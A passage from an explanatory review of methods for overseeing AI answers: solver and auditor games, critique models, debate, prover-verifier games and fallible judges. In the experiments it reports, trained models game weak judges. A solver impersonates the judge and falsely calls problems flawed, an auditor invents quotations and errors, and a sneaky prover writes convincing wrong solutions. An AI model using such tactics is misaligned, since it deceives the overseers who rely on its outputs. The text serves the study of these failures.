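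*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a similar game with different rewards for the error writer. The error writer receives 1 for an error the auditor misses, 0 for one the auditor catches, and −1 if the altered step is still correct. The auditor receives 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The judge is a set of rules that compare the altered step with a reference step, checking for instance whether two formulas are algebraically equal and whether the units make sense.

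The planted errors became subtler with training. In a dice problem, the error writer at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it took a plain average of two probabilities that needed different weights.

Juneja and colleagues used the trained auditor to check solvers' steps as they worked, allowing up to five attempts at each step. They report that solvers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate with this auditor than with the best rival checker, and 5.3 points more accurate on JEEBench, which differs from the training problems. Simple averages of the individual scores they list give smaller gains of about 2.3 and 3.1 points.

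The auditor still missed some misuses of theorems. For example, it accepted a proof that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the error writer had trouble producing mistakes of this kind. This is a general weakness of planted errors, because the auditor gets little practice on mistakes that the error writer can't produce.

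### Invented flaws

Another weakness of rewarding right verdicts is that an auditor can reach one for a bad reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained an auditor to grade mathematical proofs. The auditor gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its grade and a human expert's. An auditor that gave 0 to a fatally flawed proof therefore received the full reward even if the flaw it described didn't exist.

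An invented flaw does harm even when the grade is right, because anyone trying to repair the proof will look in the wrong place. RLAC and the coder and tester systems largely avoid this problem, since each flag identifies a particular claim or input that the judge can check. SPC's auditor writes an analysis of each step, but its reward depends only on the verdict, so it has the same weakness.

Shao and colleagues added a second checker, which reads the proof and the auditor's report and scores whether the reported flaws are real and justify the grade. They trained it on reports that mathematicians had scored. The auditor's reward became

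format × accuracy of the grade × quality of the report,

where "format" is 1 if the report has the required form and 0 if it doesn't. Because the terms multiply, a correct grade supported entirely by invented flaws earns nothing. The average quality of reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained equally accurate. But the second checker produced those quality scores itself, so some of the rise could reflect reports that exploit its blind spots.

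Confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to grade new proofs without people. The auditor wrote many reports on each proof, and the second checker assessed each alleged flaw several times. If the checker confirmed enough of the reports that gave the proof its lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received a grade of 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its grades agreed well with those of experts in spot checks. It can still pass a bad proof if every report misses the flaw.

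The reward also encouraged the solver to be honest. The solver graded its own proof, and its reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the self-assessment. A solver with a worthless proof earned 0.24 if it accurately described what was wrong and nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect. This resembles the Princeton reward for abstention, except that the solver has to attempt a proof and explain its failure. The final model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Compared with the results from the small coding models, this is much stronger evidence that a trained auditor can help produce a capable solver, though the model also used a great deal of computing time to search for proofs and check them.

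### True errors and useful feedback

An auditor can be right about an error without helping anyone fix it. In the main Princeton run, the solver broke more programs than it repaired when it revised them using the auditor's feedback. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) reward an auditor for feedback that a particular solver can use. They work on creative writing and research reports, where no tool can confirm an error, so they use another language model, gpt-oss-120B, as the judge.

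The auditor comments on every draft the solver writes, and the solver then revises the draft. The judge reads all of this and gives the auditor a score from 1 to 10. A comment earns a high score only if it identifies a real weakness, the solver follows it, and the revision improves what the comment addressed. Criticizing something that was fine should lower the auditor's score.

Kim and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones, using Qwen3-8B as both solver and auditor. Training the solver on the revisions raised its score on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, from 72.33 to 75.18 when the auditor's reward depended only on how good its comments looked, to 75.63 when the reward depended only on whether the revision was better, and to 75.96 with the full reward. Training the two models in turn raised the score to 76.72. The differences between the three rewards are small on this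 benchmark, and another model assigned the scores.

A separate test gives better evidence that the comments themselves helped. Before the solver was trained, revising with the auditor's comments raised the score by 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 for revising without comments and 0.55 for revising with comments meant for a different text.

Rewarding improvement has a drawback for a principal who mainly wants to know whether an answer is safe to use. If the solver can't repair a serious error, the auditor gets a smaller reward for reporting it than for making a modest suggestion that the solver can follow. Training could therefore steer the auditor away from the errors the principal most needs to hear about. A reward for improvement suits an auditor that acts as an editor, but one that decides which answers to stop is better rewarded for confirmed errors.

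### The reward rules compared

| System | What confirms an error | Auditor's reward | Other model's reward | Can the auditor stay silent? | Cost of a false alarm to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' RLAC | Wikipedia lookup or reference program | 1 for a confirmed flaw, otherwise 0 | Solver: the reverse | No | Only the missed reward |
| Wang and colleagues' Code-A1 | Reference program | Half for valid tests, half for hard ones | Solver: pass rate on new and stored tests | No | 0.1 per wrong expected output |
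| Li and colleagues' ATGen | Reference program | Equal parts for correct output, exposed bug and format | None, as only the auditor trains | No | The parts for correct output and exposed bug |
| Chen and colleagues' SPC | Whether solutions still succeed after the altered step | 1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one | Error writer: 1 for a real error that escapes, otherwise −1 | Yes, by approving the step | Loses 1 point |
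| Juneja and colleagues' step checker | Rules and a reference step | 1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one | Error writer: 1 if missed, 0 if caught, −1 if there is no error | Yes, by approving the step | Loses 1 point |
| Shao and colleagues' proof grader | Expert or automatic grades, plus a second checker | Accuracy of grade × quality of report | Solver: 0.76 for the proof, 0.24 for self-assessment | Yes, by grading the proof 1 | Up to the whole reward |
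| Kim and colleagues' writing critic | A judge model | 1 to 10 for valid feedback that the solver uses to improve | Solver: trains to prefer better revisions | No | A lower score |

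## How does the game relate to critique and debate?

The solver and auditor game is one of several designs in which a second model helps a judge assess answers. In critique, the second model writes comments for a human reader. In debate, two models argue, sometimes for only one turn each, and a judge picks the winner. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. These designs differ most in what the second model is rewarded for and whether it can choose to do nothing.

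| Design | What earns the second model its reward | Who decides | May it stay silent? | Can the solver reply? | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver and auditor game | Exposing a wrong answer | Software tests, a human, another model or a debate | Yes | Only if the judge is a debate | A flag, which in the coding version is a test |
| Critique, as in CriticGPT | Comments that people would rate highly | A model that imitates people's ratings | Yes, unless the designers force a comment | No | Written comments |
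| Debate | Persuading the judge | A human | No, but it may agree with its opponent | Yes | The whole exchange |
| One-turn debate | Persuading the judge that the answer is wrong | A weaker model | No | No | The answer and one objection |
| Prover-verifier game | Predicting correctly whether a solution is right | An answer key | No | No | The final answer |

### Critique for human readers

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to describe flaws in short summaries. In one example, a summary of a story's setting mentioned a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. The models learned by imitating critiques that people had written, so training did not reward them for finding real flaws or penalize them for inventing flaws. A model asked for a critique had to write one even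 if the summary was perfect.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the critiques helped by asking people to list every fault they could find in a summary and showing some of them eight critiques from the model. People without critiques found fault with 54% of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while those with critiques found fault with 78% and gave an average of 4.9.

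People might list more complaints with a model's help only because they accept bad ones, so Saunders and colleagues also used misleading summaries, each with a flaw that its human writer had planted. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The share of their complaints that were valid was about the same, 71% with help and 73% without.

Saunders and colleagues also found that models were worse at saying what was wrong with an answer than at telling that it was flawed, and they saw no clear sign that this gap was smaller for larger models. An auditor that has to explain its flags may therefore report fewer errors than it can detect.

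Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic with rewards in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their model, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family and reviewed code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors first edited the code to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

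The inserted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for in a critique. With unaltered code, they agreed less about which critique was better, and critics trained only on such code performed much worse. But the inserted bugs were more severe on average than the mistakes models make naturally, and harder for people to spot.

On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT's catch rate.

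But CriticGPT also invented bugs, and it did so more often than people. A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + length bonus × number of comments.

With a larger bonus, the critic finds more real bugs but also reports more false ones. Raising the bonus has much the same effect as raising the auditor's reward for a catch, but the designers can change the bonus without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training a solver. Pairing CriticGPT with a person helped because the person could delete bad comments. These teams found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

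CriticGPT was also useful for deciding what to review. McAleese and colleagues ran it on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference may be because the critiques influenced the reviewers, but the result is encouraging for the game, in which the auditor decides which answers reach the judge.

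McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve the training data and therefore the solver, but they didn't use CriticGPT to train a better solver. Later systems such as RLAC and Code-A1 test the idea more directly by training a solver against its critic, using tools in place of human ratings. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, later helped develop OpenAI's automated code reviewer.

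### Debate

A critic in these systems has the last word even when it is wrong, whereas debate lets the other side answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and one model's gain is the other's loss.

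Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. The first model suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of passports, or know how long they take, before the debate began.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, so training should favour honesty. Irving and colleagues say the claim needs testing, and they expect whether it holds to depend on the judge and the subject.

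The theoretical argument for debate shows how a short debate could settle a question far too large for the judge. Suppose the solver claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. It has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 80,000, so at least one is wrong, and the other model points to a wrong one. The solver then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions, the two models disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

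Irving and colleagues describe this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge that can quickly check a proposed answer can handle problems in the class NP. If the other model may make one objection, the judge can handle questions of the form "is there an answer that no objection defeats?" With more turns, ideal debaters could settle any problem in PSPACE, a much larger class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The solver and auditor game has only an answer and one objection, so in theory it covers fewer problems than a long debate.

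They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels. An honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels to support it. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the players chose them. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these games, the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. When it could win with any wrong digit, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The setting favours honesty because neither player can lie about a pixel, but the drop in accuracy supports making each side commit to a precise claim, as the Princeton auditor does when it writes a test.

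The Princeton game's rewards partly match those in debate. Under the default profile, the two models' rewards cancel out after a correct catch or a false positive, as they do in debate. They don't cancel out when the auditor stays silent or its test misses a bug. Most of the difference in incentives therefore comes from the auditor's option to stay silent.

A debater may agree with its opponent, since nobody assigns it a side. Irving and colleagues hoped that both models would learn to tell the truth, but they saw a danger similar to the problem of the idle auditor. Once both models are honest, they may lose the ability to expose lies, and one of them can then return to lying and win for a while. Training against a collection of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

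### What an opponent adds

Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues unopposed for one answer. The experimenter assigns the expert the wrong answer half the time, so consultancy tests how well a judge copes with someone who is persuasive but may be wrong.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. With AI experts, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, which is no clear difference. The AI debaters quoted less useful evidence than people did, and the AI consultants were much worse at arguing for a wrong answer.

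The advantage of debate reappeared with better AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the problems human judges bring to oversight, the same research also tested language models as judges and found that they agreed with stronger consultants more often, which made them less accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found debate more accurate than consultancy when people judged claims about COVID-19, even among those who doubted the scientific consensus. These comparisons between debate and consultancy used human judges, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests the benefit may not extend to weak AI judges.

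These error rates probably overstate the danger of listening to an ordinary solver, which isn't told to defend a wrong answer half the time. But solvers are becoming more persuasive, so the trend with stronger consultants is worrying for any judge who reads a solver's explanation without also reading an objection.

### Two ways to combine the designs

Agarwal and colleagues describe an auditor that decides whether to escalate an answer to a more extensive procedure, such as debate. Suppose the auditor flags the averaging function from the earlier example because it crashes on an empty list. The flag could start a debate in which the solver replies that the task doesn't cover empty lists, and the auditor quotes the line that does. A human judge could then settle the dispute by reading only that line.

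This arrangement saves the judge a lot of work. In the earlier example with 10,000 answers, the auditor flagged 593, so the judge would hear 593 debates instead of 10,000. The two errors the auditor missed would reach the judge only if random review selected them, and the judge would then see the solver's answer with no objection to it, much as in a consultancy. It might help to require the auditor to write its best objection to each randomly selected answer, even though it had chosen not to flag it.

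The other combination is a solver and auditor game in which the auditor has to object to every answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model solves a mathematics problem, another copy criticizes the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is the fraction *r* of the votes it wins, and the auditor's reward is 1 − *r*.

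Kenton and colleagues tried one set of instructions that told the auditor to confirm correct solutions, but the reward still favours objecting. If the auditor agreed with a correct solution and the judge accepted it unanimously, the auditor would receive nothing. If it instead raised a misleading objection that won two of the eight votes, it would receive 0.25. An objection that won no votes would leave it no worse off than agreeing, since there is no penalty for a false positive.

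As in RLAC, requiring the auditor to object keeps it active however good the solver becomes, but an objection is no longer evidence of an error. The design therefore suits a judge that uses few resources and can recognize bad arguments. Kenton and colleagues found that this training reduced reward hacking, but they had to limit the length of the objections to stop the auditor from winning almost every time. They also tried a version in which the solver could reply to the objection.

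### Making answers easier to check

Any of these auditors will struggle if the solver's work is hard to follow. The default Princeton rewards could encourage obscure code, since the solver gets a higher reward when the auditor misses an error than when it catches one. Prover-verifier games instead reward the solver for correct work that a weaker model can check.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced a game in which a powerful "prover" model tries to convince a weaker "verifier" of a particular answer, whether or not the answer is right. The verifier tries to reach the right answer. Since it can't trust the prover, it should learn to rely only on what it can check for itself. The prover corresponds roughly to the solver and the verifier to the auditor.

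Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied this to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They used two models from the GPT-4 family and a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The solver's initial training had used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the auditor's. Training alternated between the two models:

1. The auditor learns to predict whether each of the solver's solutions is correct.
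2. The solver learns to play two roles. As a "helpful" solver, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the auditor finds convincing. As a "sneaky" solver, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the auditor finds convincing.

The auditor is next trained on the tricks that fooled it, so the sneaky solver has to find new ones. Training ends when the solver can no longer fool the auditor. In one early example, the sneaky solver correctly worked out that Shawna was 9 years old, but then wrote that five times 9 is 36.

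The auditor's reward depends only on whether its predictions are accurate. It gets as much credit for recognising a right answer as a wrong one, so it doesn't need to find errors to do well. The sneaky solver also keeps supplying errors however good the helpful solver becomes. Both features protect against the loss of vigilance in the Princeton game, but they require a known right answer for every prediction. The proposed version of the Princeton game needs a verdict only on flagged answers and a random share of the rest.

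The game also made solutions easier for people to check. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), training a solver only to get right answers made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when assessing them. The prover-verifier game avoided this, but it improved the solver's accuracy only about half as much. The resulting solver got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax".

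Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. A "translator" rewrites the solution in a form that the auditor can check, without changing the answer. A second, "sneaky" translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers, and the auditor learns to tell right answers from wrong ones whichever translator wrote the argument. They prove that, at equilibrium in an idealized version of this game, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the auditor accepts every correct translation and rejects every wrong solution.

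In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 test problems and the translated solutions on 56.9%. A model they trained with an ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The ordinary version had to write its proof without reasoning privately first, and they acknowledge that this could explain some of its poor performance. They also used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

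When the solver is wrong, a faithful and convincing translation would help the error go undetected. Kim and Lee's training reduces this risk by reversing the translator's reward for especially convincing translations of wrong answers, which again requires an answer key. In the solver and auditor game, a translator could make the auditor's work easier, but only if its rewards also discouraged it from hiding the solver's mistakes.

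### Errors that neither model can find

Clear writing doesn't help if the error is too hard to find. Both models may detect that an answer is wrong without being able to locate the error. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020, after it appeared in debate experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Suppose a dishonest solver claims that the number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers above 1 into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one claim must be false, but the auditor can't tell which without finding a factor. If the auditor picks a range at random, the solver divides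 it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claims again.

In the debate about counting primes, the auditor could work out the right count for each half and point to the half that was wrong. That method fails here because the solver has turned an easy question into a set of hard ones, so an honest auditor will probably lose.

In the Princeton coding game, an auditor in this position never earns the reward for a catch. Because the default profile penalizes tests that miss a bug, even an auditor that is certain the program is wrong should stay silent unless its test has at least a 13% chance of exposing the bug, and its silence would look the same as approval. Saunders and colleagues measured a gap between noticing a flaw and describing it, which suggests that milder cases could be common.

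The problem is less serious if the auditor can raise a flag without giving a reason and the judge can check the answer independently. For a program, the judge might use a set of reference tests. But a human who depends on the auditor's explanation can't confirm an error that the auditor can't locate. Requiring evidence makes flags easier to check but also rules out some correct ones.

One solution is to make the solver write out its whole argument in enough detail for a human to check any part. For a large program, the solver would have to document how and why every piece works, which would lose much of the efficiency of debate.

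### Rewarding well-judged doubt

Prover-estimator debate offers another solution. The auditor no longer has to find the false claim. It only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and the solver has to show that these probabilities are wrong. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The solver answers the question, and the auditor estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. The solver divides its argument into smaller claims.
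3. The auditor assigns probabilities to these claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The solver says whether the auditor's earlier estimate was too high, too low or about right, and earns a reward if the new probabilities support it. The auditor loses the same amount.
5. The solver chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats until the claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

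In the example with ten ranges, suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false and neither model knows which. The auditor can say that the number is certainly not prime and that each claim has a 90% chance of being true. These statements are consistent because any of the ten claims could be the false one. The claim the solver picks to pursue will probably be true, in which case the auditor's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the solver hides the error again at the next level, the estimate there is off by at most about 0.01. The solver therefore earns very little, and the auditor defends the right conclusion without finding a factor.

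Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an auditor with somewhat more computing power than the solver can, on average, keep a dishonest solver's reward low, even when the solver hides its errors this way. They also prove that an honest solver can earn a higher reward, but only under two assumptions.

First, the solver has to be able to answer every smaller question its argument raises. The argument can't rest on lucky guesses or on claims the solver can't defend.

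Second, the argument has to be "stable", so that a little doubt about each smaller claim creates only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs ten separate steps to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step could mean that the argument always fails.

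Three of the authors found and corrected a mistake in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the proof. In the corrected theorem, the honest solver's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the argument is divided. With three divisions, this is 1/256 for the drug example and 1/10,000 for the argument with ten essential steps. Noise in real training could easily hide rewards that small. The proof also allows the auditor's computation to grow by a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* smaller claims, which is about a billion when *q* is ten. A trained model might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

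The game rejects an argument that is too fragile, whether it is true or false. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest the solver would have to supply enough tests to make its program convincing as a whole, even if no single test was decisive. A program with a bug nobody could find would then fail for lack of evidence, and so would a correct program if the solver couldn't supply enough tests.

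## What happens when a fallible judge decides whether the auditor was right?

The simple theory assumes the judge is never wrong, and the coding experiments came close to that by using reference tests. Most tasks have no such tests, so the judge would have to be a person, another model or a debate, any of which can be wrong. A judge's mistakes weaken the penalty for bad answers and reward both models for learning to persuade the judge. Several experiments in 2026 tested how serious this problem is.

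### How judge errors weaken the penalty

Agarwal and colleagues add three error rates to their model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε (epsilon) | Chance that a careful solver is wrong by accident, or a careless one right by luck | 0.1 |
| κ_tp (kappa) | Chance that the judge condemns a wrong answer | 0.8 |
| κ_fp | Chance that the judge condemns a right answer | 0.2 |

With the example values, a careful solver is right 90% of the time. The judge rules against 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so an audit of a careful solver leads to a penalty 26% of the time. A solver that cuts corners is wrong 90% of the time, and an audit leads to a penalty 74% of the time. Cutting corners therefore raises an audited solver's risk of a penalty by only 48 percentage points. The increase would be 100 points if the judge made no mistakes, careful solvers were always right, and solvers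 that cut corners were always wrong.

In general, the deterrent effect of each audit shrinks by the factor

(1 − 2ε)(κ_tp − κ_fp),

and the audit rate at the balance point becomes

audit rate = Ω / [(1 − 2ε)(κ_tp − κ_fp)(r_A − r_M)].

In the earlier example, with a temptation of 0.5 and a penalty gap of 2, the rate rises from 25% to about 52%.

More auditing can't always make up for a poor judge. Suppose the judge condemns 70% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. The factor is then 0.24, so even if the auditor checks everything, a solver that cuts corners gains 0.5 points and loses only 0.48 on average. A larger penalty would restore the deterrent, but a careful solver would also receive it in 43% of audits. If the solver could decline tasks, it might well learn to decline most of them.

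Judge errors affect the auditor's rewards too, because the auditor receives its catch reward whenever the judge condemns an answer, including a right one. Of every 100 answers from the careful solver in the first example, the judge would condemn 26, and 18 of those would be right. If the catch reward is large enough, these verdicts alone make it worthwhile to audit everything. The condition is

λ r_catch > (1 − λ) r_fp + r_audit,

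where λ is the share of a careful solver's answers that the judge condemns, here 0.26. With the other rewards from the earlier example, the condition holds once the catch reward exceeds about 3.6. With a perfect judge and the same rate of honest mistakes, the figure is 11.

Above that point, the game can settle with a solver that always tries to be right and an auditor that sends every answer to the judge. Neither gains by changing, but the principal has to have every answer reviewed, and more than two thirds of the auditor's catches are false. Raising the catch reward is a good way to keep the auditor working when the judge is perfect, but the principal has much less room to raise it when the judge is unreliable.

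An auditor that reads the answers can compensate for some of the judge's errors. Suppose it sends 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones to the judge in the first example. The judge then condemns 64% of all wrong answers and 2% of all right ones. That 62-point difference is slightly larger than the 60 points the judge would achieve by reviewing everything. But an auditor that sent 20% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones would remove the deterrent, since the judge would condemn 16% of each. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the judge may be less accurate on the answers it receives than on answers in general.

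All these formulas treat the judge's mistakes as random, which is probably too optimistic. A judge that catches 80% of errors on average might catch every arithmetic slip and miss every misused theorem. A solver in training would then lose no reward by misusing theorems, and its errors would increasingly be the kind the judge misses. The controller that picks the rewards might not detect this, because without reference tests it would have to estimate the principal's value from the judge's verdicts. Agarwal and colleagues note that such an estimate isn't the same as true correctness. It could rise because the solver makes fewer errors or because its errors have become more convincing.

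### Training against a weaker judge

The best evidence on this problem comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained one model as both solver and auditor, with a weaker model as the judge. The trained model was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge got 66.7% of the problems right when solving them itself. The solver started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

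The tasks were mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. In the main runs, the rewards came from the judge's votes, and Kenton and colleagues used an answer key only to measure results. For comparison, they trained one solver without an auditor and another with rewards from the answer key.

| Training | Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
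|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | Judge's votes | 72.6% | 3 |
| Solver and auditor | Judge's votes after reading an objection | 74.7% | 4 |
| Solver alone | Answer key | 77.3% | 1 |

Adding the auditor produced a modest gain of two percentage points, which closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the gain is real at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

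The larger difference came after the peak. When the solver trained alone, the judge approved more and more of its solutions while their accuracy fell. With an auditor, accuracy and the judge's agreement with the answer key both stayed near their peaks for much longer. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't tell when to stop training.

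The solver that trained alone found crude ways to win votes. It added comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the absent auditor, used authoritative language, and declared that some problems were flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver with an auditor didn't develop the same habits, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

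Tricks for fooling the judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. In runs with only a fifth of the training problems, rewards from the answer key carried over much less well, while rewards from the judge were less affected. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If so, training on a few tasks with an easily fooled judge could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

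Two simpler remedies did worse than having no auditor. One showed the judge two solutions and asked it to choose the better one, and the other required the solver to write in short numbered steps. The auditor therefore seems to have helped in a way that changing the format didn't.

### What the auditor learned

Early in training, the auditor often conceded that a solution was right. Late in training it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections were good, pointing to skipped steps or unjustified claims. Others were nitpicks, such as a complaint that a problem didn't specify real or complex numbers. These nitpicks sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

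Length was a more serious problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. All three kept the game balanced enough for the solver to learn. At 150 words the auditor became more aggressive, used bold text for emphasis and occasionally dominated the game, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. The drawback of these limits is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think an auditor will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

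They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The auditor then relied mostly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. It invented quotations from the solver's work, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put its claims in capital letters.

Letting the solver reply helped in this case. The weakened judge stayed accurate for longest when the solver could answer the objection, and for the shortest time when there was no auditor. With a reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as the one trained with an auditor and the stronger judge. The solver's replies also used capital letters and accused the auditor of misconduct, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference in preliminary tests.

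Another experiment separately tested whether the auditor could learn to recognize correct solutions and whether it could learn to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped training the solver and rewarded the auditor using the answer key. The auditor became reasonably good at saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when it had to lead the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to provide useful feedback, or too hard to change.

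In the solver and auditor game, a flag earns a reward only if the judge upholds it. An auditor could correctly identify and explain an error and still lose a point because the judge rules it a false positive. Over many rounds, the auditor would learn to stop reporting that kind of error and report the kinds the judge is more likely to accept.

The Princeton rewards give the auditor less reason to bluff than Kenton and colleagues' do, because it can decline to flag an answer and loses reward for a false positive. But the penalty discourages a false flag only if the judge recognises it as false. The weakened judge believed many of the invented quotations, so an auditor with the Princeton rewards might have earned a catch reward for them. Requiring a test that a computer can run, as in the coding game, is a better protection because the judge doesn't have to trust the auditor's claims.

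In these experiments, rewards mostly overcame instructions to misbehave. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, training brought it back to roughly the same peak accuracy as a solver with ordinary instructions, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. But when they also told the auditor to mislead the weakened judge, the auditor kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training because doing so won votes. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much, while the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues call prompted misbehaviour a mild test, since a model that had learned to mislead during earlier training might be harder to correct.

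### When an objection helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a weak judge benefits from a second opinion, without training any models. A stronger model answered a question, and a copy of it, acting as the auditor, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The auditor was free to agree and wasn't rewarded for persuading the judge, so the experiment tested an honest auditor more than a combative one.

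The first version covered 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. For example, if 60.8% of answers were right, a judge that approved everything would be correct 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378.

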